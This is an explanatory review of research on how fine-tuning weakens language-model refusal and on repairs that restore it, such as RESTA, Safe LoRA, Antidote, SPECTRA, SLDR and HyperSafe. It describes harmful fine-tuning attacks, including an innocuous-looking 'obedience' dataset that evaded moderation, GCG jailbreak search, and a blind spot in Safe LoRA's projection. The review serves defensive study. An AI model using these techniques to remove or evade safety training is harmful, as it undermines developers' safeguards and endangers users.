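# How long repairs to a language model's refusal last after fine-tuning

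## How fine-tuning weakens refusal and what a repair is

In a large language model, refusal means declining harmful requests. Developers train a model to do this before release. Companies then train the model further on new data to adapt it to their own work, which can weaken refusal, sometimes so much that the model answers almost anything. Researchers have proposed many ways to restore refusal. A method that works at first may still fail later, when someone trains the model again or deliberately tries to break its refusal, so researchers need to test separately how long the repair lasts.

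### Refusal training, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, and it learns harmful material along with everything else. Developers later train it to refuse harmful requests. In the simplest form of this training, they collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to produce the refusal. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, did this to two open models with about 10,000 harmful queries and refusals that GPT-4o wrote. Afterwards, neither model gave an unsafe answer to any request in their test set. Large developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. A model trained to refuse in this way is called aligned. It still holds the harmful material, but according to Guo and colleagues, alignment makes that material lead to a refusal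 instead of an answer and changes nothing else about it.

Fine-tuning is more training, on a smaller dataset. Each example holds a request *u* and a wanted answer *a*. The model's behaviour depends on its weights θ, the billions of numbers inside it, and fine-tuning finds a change Δθ that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible:

minimise over Δθ the sum of −log p(*a* | *u*; θ + Δθ) over all examples

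The fine-tuning loss covers harmful requests only if the training examples include them. If the examples are all customer emails, the loss doesn't penalize a change that helps the model with those emails but also makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition, BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is *d* × *k*, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

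*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 by 4,096 as a typical matrix size and 8 as a typical rank. The full matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. An engineer can merge BA into W before deployment and subtract it later to get the original back. A defender who has both the aligned model and the fine-tuned one can also compute the update exactly by subtraction, without seeing the training data.

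### What fine-tuning does to refusal

Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful examples. Harmful fine-tuning uses data that includes answers to harmful requests, whether or not anyone intended harm. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that a customer may upload harmful examples because nobody checked the file, which they think happens more often than deliberate attack. They write the harmful share of the data as *p* and treat benign fine-tuning as the case where *p* is zero.

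Either kind can undo refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

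| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. Another test falls between the two kinds of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that had no toxic content but a hostile purpose, which was to make the model put obedience first. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples, and a filter that looks only for harmful text would have let them through. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 0% to 87.3%.

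Both models are now several generations old, but later work has confirmed the result on newer ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, used LoRA to train six aligned models from four families on 100 harmful examples each. Before training, every model refused at least 91% of the harmful test prompts; afterwards, none refused more than 6%. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with public weights, adjusting the settings for each model. For every model, they found at least one attack that made it far more harmful while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.85 after hostile attacks and 0.35 after benign fine-tuning.

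Benign fine-tuning gives much less uniform results. Guo and colleagues report the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that get an answer the judge rates unsafe. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised this rate from below 8% to between about 60% and 86%, depending on the model and its earlier alignment. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the rate at 24.5% or lower, and in some models it barely changed. LoRA gave less protection with more data, and after 5,000 examples the highest rate was 58.8%.

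Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far of how benign fine-tuning affects refusal, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and counted refusal as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points, which happened in 84 versions. General instruction data caused most of the weakening. Training on Alpaca, one such dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusal, but maths training raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points.

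*DataRx* (2026) concludes that well-meaning users can produce harmful models even through narrow, task-specific fine-tuning. Its experiments compared learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and the higher rate usually gave better task accuracy. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger learning rates do more damage on Alpaca. So the settings probably matter as well as the data, and a fine-tuner who chooses them for task performance alone may be choosing the riskier ones.

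### The refusal direction and its drift

Some repairs act on a model's internal signals, and they rest on a finding about how refusal looks from inside. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These lists are the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded them for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, averaged each group and subtracted:

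r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

If activations had only two numbers, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give r = (2, 0), because the averages differ by 2 in the first number and match in the second. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the subtraction is the same. The researchers computed a candidate r for every layer and for each token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. They kept the candidate that influenced refusal most cleanly and called it the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, such as listing the health benefits of yoga, and erasing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. The result held in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

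Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. But pushing a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). A single direction is therefore still an adequate description for turning refusal up or down.

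Fine-tuning can disturb refusal in more than one way, including by rotating the refusal direction itself. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) recomputed this direction at intervals while fine-tuning three models on reasoning and dialogue data. They compared each new direction with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The direction moved steadily away from the original in all three models, fastest during the first pass through the data. The drift was always strong in the deeper layers, close to the output.

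Fine-tuning can also weaken the signal that harmful prompts produce along the aligned model's refusal direction. Cao and colleagues measured this at the last token before the answer begins. Where fine-tuning had weakened refusal, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction fell to a median of 43% of its original size, compared with 88% where refusal had survived. One of their examples is a request for help with robbing a bank, scored on a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. The request initially scored 1.02 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model refused. After Alpaca training, the request scored 0.52 and the model complied. After the same amount of training on maths problems, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused. Harmful data can cause both changes at once. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and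 Amiri (2026) found that training on only ten harmful examples moved activations out of the region associated with refusal and also shifted the region itself.

The model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones survives fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the aligned model's activations at the last token of the request and applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. It separated the two groups about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Lee and colleagues also found the groups still separable after harmful fine-tuning, though less cleanly. They found that models with no refusal training separate the same prompts almost as well. The distinction comes from pretraining, so its survival is weak evidence of how much of the alignment is left.

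It is less clear whether drift causes the loss of refusal. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Du and colleagues penalised movement along the refusal direction during training and got safer models, which suggests that drift is a cause. But strong penalties also impaired learning of the task, so part of the benefit may come from changing the model less. Guo and colleagues copied the aligned model's final-layer activations into a fine-tuned model and recovered 96.9% of refusal's original margin over compliance. This is limited evidence about the cause, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the first word of the answer. Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, they restored refusal by copying in the aligned model's activations about halfway up, even though the layers above kept their harmful training, so those layers could evidently still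 produce a refusal given the right input.

If fine-tuning mostly breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it, then restoring refusal should take little training. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that ten refusal examples reversed the damage from fine-tuning on 100 benign ones. But a link that broke so easily the first time may break again after it is repaired.

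### Defences before, during and after fine-tuning

Researchers classify defences by when they are applied. A defence applied before fine-tuning makes the aligned model more resistant to harm from later training, for instance by simulating attacks during alignment. It needs no cooperation from whoever fine-tunes the model. According to *Antibody* (2026), such defences may be too inflexible to work when fine-tuning runs for many steps or uses a large learning rate.

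A defence during fine-tuning changes the training itself. The company can filter the data, freeze some layers or mix in refusal examples. Qi and colleagues tried the last method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones. The resulting harmfulness rate was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples and 1.8% before fine-tuning.

Defences applied after fine-tuning try to make the finished model safe again. *Surgery* (2026) describes them as adjustments to the model's weights or internal representations. A repair is a defence of this kind, meaning any change made after fine-tuning to restore refusal while keeping what the fine-tuning taught. Going back to the aligned model would also restore refusal, but it would lose that training. Huang and colleagues note that providers do not usually repeat safety alignment after each customer's job, because the full process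 costs too much per request and may make the model worse at the customer's task. A practical repair therefore has to be cheaper and more selective. *Antibody* argues that repairs give the company running the service more control over the safety of what it releases, since many other defences work only under particular training settings.

Three parties have an interest in how well this works. The model developer trains and aligns the original model. The fine-tuner adapts it to a task. The attacker wants a version that complies with harmful requests, and may be a customer who uploads hostile data or a stranger with a copy of the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, in which the attacker publishes a tampered LoRA update for others to download. What each party can do depends on who holds the weights. In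 a fine-tuning service, a company trains the model on a customer's data and serves the result from its own machines, so the customer controls only the data. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change, the developer cannot make anyone apply a repair or leave it in place.

A developer considering a repair would want to know how it restores refusal and what it requires, such as a saved copy of the aligned model. The developer also needs a measurable definition of "lasting". It is harder to establish whether the repair survives further training on ordinary or hostile data, and whether it withstands an attacker who knows the method and plans around it. Once the weights are public, anyone can train or attack the model unobserved. The answers determine how far the evidence supports the common view that repairs mainly suit companies that fine-tune models for customers and apply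 the repair before deployment.

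## How the main repairs work

Much of a model's refusal training seems to survive fine-tuning. If it didn't, the developer would have to align the model again from the start instead of making a quick repair that takes little compute. The surviving training helps explain why very different methods can all restore refusal, at least when researchers test the model right after the repair.

### Why a few examples can restore refusal

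Guo and colleagues ran their recovery tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Ten refusals reversed the damage from fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, bringing the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, fifty refusals were enough.

They also restored some refusal without any training by making the model begin every answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version of Llama they had earlier aligned on about 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version aligned on only 256. They then converted the activations at each layer into the words the model would favour if it stopped there. After benign fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but compliance words gained strength earlier and ended up stronger.

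Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning disconnects refusal without erasing it. The apology test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because text that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline something, and even a model with no refusal training would probably continue that way. Stronger evidence is that the same words worked much better in the version with more refusal training, which suggests that some of that training survived. The ten-example result might also be explained by refusals being short and similar, so that a model could learn them quickly without any earlier alignment. Training a never-aligned model on the same ten examples would show how much of the speed comes from earlier alignment.

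Recovery restored refusal but little of the capability lost in fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had cut one Llama version's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 66.5% to 30.6%, and recovery raised it only to 32.7%. In two of the four fully fine-tuned models, recovery also lowered accuracy on a reading test, by 10.6 and 13.0 points. Models fine-tuned with LoRA hardly changed. None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal, so the recovered models may have reached their low attack success rates partly by refusing too much.

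### RESTA and the safety vector

Retraining on refusals is one way to reconnect them. Another is to work out how the weights differ between a safe model and an unsafe one, and add the difference back. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!*, call their version RESTA. They start with the aligned model and make an unaligned copy by training it on answers to 100 harmful questions. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives a safety vector:

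δ = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

They then add a fraction γ of this vector to the fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γδ

For example, a weight that is 1.0 in the aligned model and 0.6 in the unaligned copy has an entry of 0.4 in the safety vector. If fine-tuning has moved that weight to 0.7 and γ is 0.5, the repaired weight is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9.

Subtracting an unaligned copy of the finished chat model is meant to isolate the effect of safety training. Subtracting the pretrained model, which has had no refusal training, would also capture the effect of helpfulness training, because developers usually train for both together.

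RESTA assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights in two ways: it adds something useful for the task and subtracts λ times the safety vector δ. Adding back γδ leaves a shortfall of (λ − γ)δ unless γ equals λ. Nobody can observe λ directly, so someone has to choose γ. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. They also used one vector for every LoRA task and another for every full fine-tuning task, so how well the method works depends on how similar the damage is across tasks.

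RESTA's developers tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat after training the model on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code, and on maths. On their set of 550 harmful questions, the original model gave unsafe answers 2.2% of the time. LoRA fine-tuning raised this to an average of 33.6%, and RESTA reduced it to 13.2%. After full fine-tuning, RESTA reduced the average from 22.2% to 4.7%. The 100 questions used to build the safety vector came from the same set, so these figures overstate the repair's effect, but it also worked on three other sets of questions. On one of them, which covers 98 topics, unsafe answers after LoRA fine-tuning fell from 18.2% to 5.9%.

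Randomly deleting 30% of the fine-tuning's changes to the weights, and enlarging the rest to compensate, made RESTA slightly more effective on LoRA-tuned models. The language of the questions mattered more. In Vietnamese, LoRA-tuned models gave unsafe answers 53.6% of the time before the repair and 27.4% after it, compared with 10.2% for the original model. Refusal was therefore weaker in Vietnamese to begin with, and the repair recovered less of it.

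### Safe LoRA and projection

RESTA adds the same correction whatever the fine-tuning did. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, work on the fine-tuning update itself and try to keep only the safe part. They too need two reference checkpoints, one aligned and one not, and they subtract them separately for each layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

V represents the direction in which alignment moved that layer's weights. By default, the unaligned checkpoint is the developer's pretrained model, so V also reflects the helpfulness training that Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to exclude. This may matter little in practice, because using an aligned model ruined by harmful fine-tuning as the unaligned checkpoint worked almost as well.

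The next step is to project the LoRA update ΔW onto the subspace that V defines. The standard projection matrix is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and ĈΔW is the part of the update that lies in directions alignment also used. Suppose that updates had only two numbers and that alignment had moved the weights only along the first axis. An update of (3, 4) would then become (3, 0).

Projecting every layer would discard too much of what the model had learned about its task, so Safe LoRA compares each layer's update with its projection by cosine similarity and substitutes the projection only if the similarity falls below a threshold τ. For the update (3, 4) and its projection (3, 0), the similarity is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would replace the update and a threshold of 0.5 would keep it.

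If V is a square matrix with an inverse, Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues also offer an approximation, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. It emphasizes directions in which alignment changed the weights more, so it has an effect even when Ĉ would not. It takes under a hundredth of a second per layer, compared with about two seconds for Ĉ, and in their tests it did slightly better on both safety and general ability.

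After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples and repaired with the approximate version of Safe LoRA, its answers to harmful requests averaged 1.06 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Llama-2 needed the projection in about 11% of its layers, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed it in up to 35%. The threshold for projecting a layer therefore has to suit the model, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) tuned it between 0.1 and 1.0 when applying Safe LoRA to four model families. For Qwen-2, one of the four, changing the reference model left most of the projections the same.

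The projection ignores the sign of an update. An update equal to −V would turn the aligned weights back into the unaligned ones, but Safe LoRA would keep it because it lies entirely inside the subspace and has a similarity of 1. The method therefore depends on harmful updates pointing outside the subspace. They evidently did in these tests, where nobody had designed the training data with the projection in mind.

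### Antidote, Panacea and the effect of damage

Some repairs need no reference checkpoint. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, try to find the weights responsible for harmful answers and set them to zero. They run a set of harmful requests and answers through the fine-tuned model and score every weight:

score of weight *j* = |w_j| × average size of the input that w_j multiplies

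A weight of 0.5 whose input typically has size 4 scores 2.0, while a weight of −0.9 whose input has size 1 scores 0.9. Large scores mean that a weight contributes a lot when the model processes harmful material. Antidote marks a chosen share of the highest-scoring weights in a mask *m*, with 1 for each weight it will delete and 0 for the rest, and computes

w_repaired = (1 − *m*) × w_fine-tuned

one weight at a time. There is no further training.

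Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it on film-review classification with various shares of harmful data mixed in. Their harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions that a moderation model flagged. Pruning with Antidote lowered the average score across all the mixtures from 73.5 to 60.9. When the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful, pruning did not lower the score, which was 52.3 before and 52.9 after.

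The weights Antidote deletes are probably not specifically the harmful ones. Huang and colleagues scored the weights again using benign data instead of harmful data, and the average harmful score after pruning rose only from 67.4 to 68.5. The increase should have been much larger if Antidote were removing a distinct harmful part of the model.

Random damage has a similar effect. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of a harmfully fine-tuned model. They found that more noise led to fewer harmful answers but also reduced accuracy on the task the model had just learned, to 0.7% at the highest noise level. A badly damaged model can't answer any request competently, harmful or not, so a low harmful score is poor evidence of restored refusal unless the model can still perform its task.

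Panacea, their proposed repair, replaces the random noise with a carefully chosen change. Let h(w) be the model's loss on harmful examples, which is high when the model finds harmful answers improbable. Its gradient ∇h(w) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest. Panacea adds

ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

where ρ sets the size of the change. If the gradient were (3, 4), which has length 5, and ρ were 1, the change would be (0.6, 0.8).

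Panacea also prepares for this change during fine-tuning. At each step it recalculates ε and adjusts the weights both to learn the task and to make the harmful loss rise as much as possible once ε is added. It adds the final ε when training ends. In the researchers' tests, this reduced the average harmful score by up to 21.2%. But whoever applies Panacea must also control the fine-tuning, so it cannot repair a model that someone else has already finished training.

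### SPECTRA and the refusal direction

Raising the loss on harmful answers makes them less likely but doesn't necessarily make refusals more likely. SPECTRA, from *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), acts on refusal more directly. It takes the refusal direction r from the aligned model and builds it into the fine-tuned model's weights.

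The researchers first run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and record the outputs of a weight matrix W. They find the few directions that account for most of those outputs, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. The matrix Π projects onto these directions, so it keeps the part of an output that is typical of harmful prompts. The repair is then a single formula:

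W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

The effect is easier to see on one output. If the old matrix turns some input into h, the new one turns it into

h′ = h + βr, where β = α rᵀ Π h

So SPECTRA pushes the output along the refusal direction, and the size of the push, β, depends on the output itself. Take r = (1, 0), let Π project onto the first axis and set α = 0.5. For an activation of h = (2, 1):

- Π keeps the first number and drops the second, giving (2, 0).
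- rᵀ measures how much of this lies along r, which is 2.
- β is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so h′ = (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (3, 1).

For (0.1, 1), the same steps give β = 0.05 and h′ = (0.15, 1). The first activation, which already had a strong refusal signal, moves by 1, while the second moves by only 0.05. Chhabra and colleagues expect activations like the first from harmful prompts and like the second from harmless ones, so the repair should have little effect on harmless prompts.

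In this example, SPECTRA multiplies the first number by 1.5. If fine-tuning had reduced that number to zero, the multiplication would have no effect. An activation of (−2, 1) would become (−3, 1), which is further from refusal. SPECTRA therefore depends on refusal surviving in a weakened form, as Guo and colleagues concluded it does.

The repair works less well with the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction than with the aligned model's. Chhabra and colleagues compared the two on a medical version of Llama-2, using a simpler form of the repair without Π. GCG, an automated search for extra text that makes a model comply, succeeded 31% of the time before the repair, 25% after a repair with the fine-tuned model's direction, and 4% after one with the aligned model's. At the last token before the answer, the push along the aligned model's direction was much stronger for harmful prompts than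 for harmless ones, while the push along the fine-tuned model's direction showed only a weak difference.

After fine-tuning, harmful prompts produced about a quarter less signal along the refusal direction than they had in the aligned model. Almost none of this loss came from weights in the layer that SPECTRA repairs. Instead, that layer received a weaker input from earlier layers. SPECTRA compensates for the weaker input later in the network but doesn't repair the earlier layers.

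The table below shows the results of the full method. Its first three columns of figures give attack success rates before and after the repair. The last gives the change in over-refusal, measured on 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain harmful requests | GCG | Harmful requests in the model's field | Over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 |
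| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

SPECTRA worked very well on the Gemma-2 finance model, the only one that had lost much of its refusal of plain harmful requests. The Llama-2 models still refused every such request before the repair, so their results mostly show whether SPECTRA makes a model harder to trick. It did little for the finance version of Llama-2, where the GCG attack still succeeded almost half the time and two other attacks succeeded exactly as often as before.

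SPECTRA increases over-refusal much less than rival methods do. On the same five models, the average rise was 0.2 points for SPECTRA, 15.0 for *SafeMERGE*, which merges selected layers with those of a safer model, and 94.0 for a method that adds the refusal direction to every activation. The last method makes a model refuse nearly everything. But most Alpaca instructions sound nothing like a harmful request, so a set of harmless questions about poisons or weapons would be a stricter test.

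### Repairs that act when the model answers

SPECTRA's push varies with the request but is always present in the weights. Two other methods explicitly judge each request and leave the fine-tuned model unchanged if the request looks harmless.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, begin by looking for the layers with the most influence on refusal. They take the aligned model, strengthen or weaken one layer at a time by 10% or 20%, and count how often it refuses harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as "kill time". Each layer gets a score:

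score = (refusals with the layer strengthened − refusals with it weakened) / size of the change

If strengthening a layer by 10% produces 20 more refusals than weakening it by 10%, the score is 20 / 0.1 = 200. Layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has this score, the highest in the model. Layer 12 has the lowest, −185, so strengthening it makes the model refuse less.

After fine-tuning, SLDR trains a small LoRA adapter on these two layers alone, using 100 harmful prompts with safe answers. It then decides separately for each request whether to switch the adapter on. To do this it keeps two sets of reference prompts, one harmful and one benign, and compares the new request's activation with each:

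S = average similarity to harmful prompts − average similarity to benign prompts

A request with an average similarity of 0.8 to the harmful prompts and 0.6 to the benign ones has S = 0.2. If S is above zero, the request goes to the model with the adapter on. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers with the adapter off.

Zhang and colleagues' own comparison gives little support to their claim that the choice of both layers is essential. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful score was 0.2 whether they trained both layers or only the higher-scoring one, and 0.9 when they trained all the other layers instead. In Mistral-7B, the scores for every choice were between 0.0 and 0.2. Training almost any layers seems to work, which again suggests that refusal is easy to restore.

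The router that chooses between the two paths matters more. It worked well on three further sets of harmful requests, where SLDR cut the harmful score from between 11 and 16 to below 2. SLDR reduced the score much less for requests in Zulu, from 66.8 to 61.5, and for hand-written jailbreaks collected from social media, from 18.2 to 15.5. A router of this kind can fail to classify a request as harmful, and the model then doesn't use the repaired layers.

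*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged. It adds a separate network, 3–4% of the model's size, that reads the model's activations and gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above a threshold get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest normally.

Training a new classifier for every fine-tuned model would take time, so HyperSafe generates one. It runs about 50 sample prompts from the model's own field through the fine-tuned model and averages the activations at each layer. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes these averages and outputs all the classifier's weights at once. Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 18 fine-tuned versions of a model and tested it on four others, repeating this with different splits until they had tested 12. They did this for both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

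Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the set of questions. With HyperSafe, the rate was below 1% for every test model. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety classifier with 12 billion parameters, missed 6.5% and 6.7% of the prompts in two sets that neither system had trained on, while HyperSafe missed almost none.

It isn't clear how much of this success comes from tailoring the classifier to each model. Cao and colleagues' single classifier worked unchanged on all 138 of their fine-tuned versions, and a classifier that Aliev and colleagues generated for a LoRA-tuned model worked just as well, unchanged, on a fully fine-tuned one. A single classifier for all versions of a model might do nearly as well and would be simpler.

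### The cost in task accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared how much several repairs lowered the task accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The results are averages over training sets with 0% to 20% harmful data.

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.54 | 92.39% |
| Antidote | 1.50 | 84.86% |
| Panacea | 5.20 | 89.29% |
| SLDR | 0.08 | 92.32% |

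Antidote and Panacea both gave up some accuracy for safety, while SLDR gave up almost none. This comparison comes from the SLDR paper, and the other methods' results depend on the settings chosen there. The results also depend heavily on the model. On Mistral-7B, the harmful score was 49.4 without any defence, 37.9 with Panacea, 7.1 with Antidote and 0.1 with SLDR.

Harmful scores from different papers are not comparable. Antidote scored 60.9 in tests by its developers, Huang and colleagues, and 1.5 in tests by Zhang and colleagues, mainly because the models were so different before the repair. Huang and colleagues aligned a pretrained Llama-2 themselves and fine-tuned it with a higher learning rate than Zhang and colleagues used. Before pruning, it gave harmful answers most of the time. Zhang and colleagues started with a model that Meta had aligned, and they used a different classifier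 to judge the answers.

SLDR stays accurate because the router keeps ordinary requests away from the adapter, which would make the model much worse at them. In another test, on sorting news articles by topic, the researchers left the adapter on for every request. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 72.7%, while the harmful score improved only from 0.3 to 0.1.

Retraining on refusals can be even worse. Aliev and colleagues tested a method that repairs a model with a single refusal example. Across 12 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, it cut harmful answers on one question set from 22.4% to 0.7%, but average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. Accuracy hardly changed on some tasks but fell from 86.6% to 18.8% on a set of school science questions. HyperSafe averaged 68.5% on the same tasks, although it lost more than three points on two of the 12 models. It also starts to block harmless requests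 when it has too few sample prompts.

The repairs that edit the weights by formula vary widely in how much they lower task scores. RESTA lowered them by about 2.4% of their value after LoRA fine-tuning and 0.5% after full fine-tuning. SPECTRA left scores in the models' own fields roughly unchanged. Its largest loss on a general test was five points, in the same Gemma-2 finance model that gained the most safety. Antidote's users can trade accuracy for safety by deleting a larger share of the weights. In its developers' tests, deleting 1% gave a harmful score of 73.6 and accuracy of 95.0%, deleting 10% gave 64.6 and 93.4%, and deleting 25% gave 57.0 and 80.1%.

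Repairs that leave harmless requests alone clearly have the fewest side effects. But they depend entirely on a classifier, and the Zulu results show how badly a classifier can fail on requests unlike those it was trained on.

### Where each repair sits

A repair can change the model's weights, add a removable adapter or work outside the model. The methods also differ in what they require besides the fine-tuned model, and these requirements limit who can use them.

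| Where the repair sits | Method | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Retraining on refusals | A few refusal examples |
| In the weights | RESTA | An aligned model and an unaligned copy |
| In the weights | Safe LoRA | An aligned and an unaligned model |
| In the weights | Antidote | Harmful examples |
| In the weights | Panacea | Harmful examples and control of the fine-tuning |
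| In the weights | SPECTRA | The aligned model, with harmful and harmless prompts |
| In a removable adapter | SLDR | The aligned model, 100 refusal examples and a router with reference prompts |
| Outside the model | HyperSafe | A hypernetwork trained in advance, and about 50 sample prompts |

RESTA, Antidote and SPECTRA change the model's weights, so any copy of the repaired model includes the repair. Later training can change those same weights again. SLDR and HyperSafe leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and add separate parts to the model. A copy without those parts will answer harmful requests as readily as the model did before the repair.

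Safe LoRA makes its repair in the weights, but these may belong to the task adapter, which engineers can store separately from the original model. Deleting that adapter removes both the repair and the task training, leaving the original aligned model.

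## What it means for a repair to last, and how that is tested

No repair survives every later change to the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make them difficult to remove. A claim that a repair lasts therefore has to state which kind of change the repair survives, and how much of it.

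### A definition of durability

Durability relates a repair to a later change and a budget, which is the amount of that change. Let M₀ be the repaired model and Mₖ the same model after *k* more training steps of some stated kind *c*. R is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model refuses, U is its score on useful work, and *u* is the lowest useful score a tester will accept. Then

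D(*c*, *k*) = R(Mₖ), provided that U(Mₖ) ≥ *u*

A tester can also set the budget in training examples, *n*, instead of steps.

Suppose a company applies repair A to one copy of its customer-service model and repair B to another. At first, each copy refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. The company then trains both copies for 500 steps on new customer emails, and both still handle emails well. Copy A now refuses 90 of the requests and copy B refuses 40, so D(emails, 500) is 0.90 for repair A and 0.40 for repair B. Training on other data might reverse the order.

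Real models that start out about equally safe can also diverge after further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained Mistral-7B on several styles of safe answer. With two of the styles, the model at first gave harmful answers 15.7% and 18.3% of the time, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. After further training on harmless data, the rates rose to 85.2% and 73.2% respectively.

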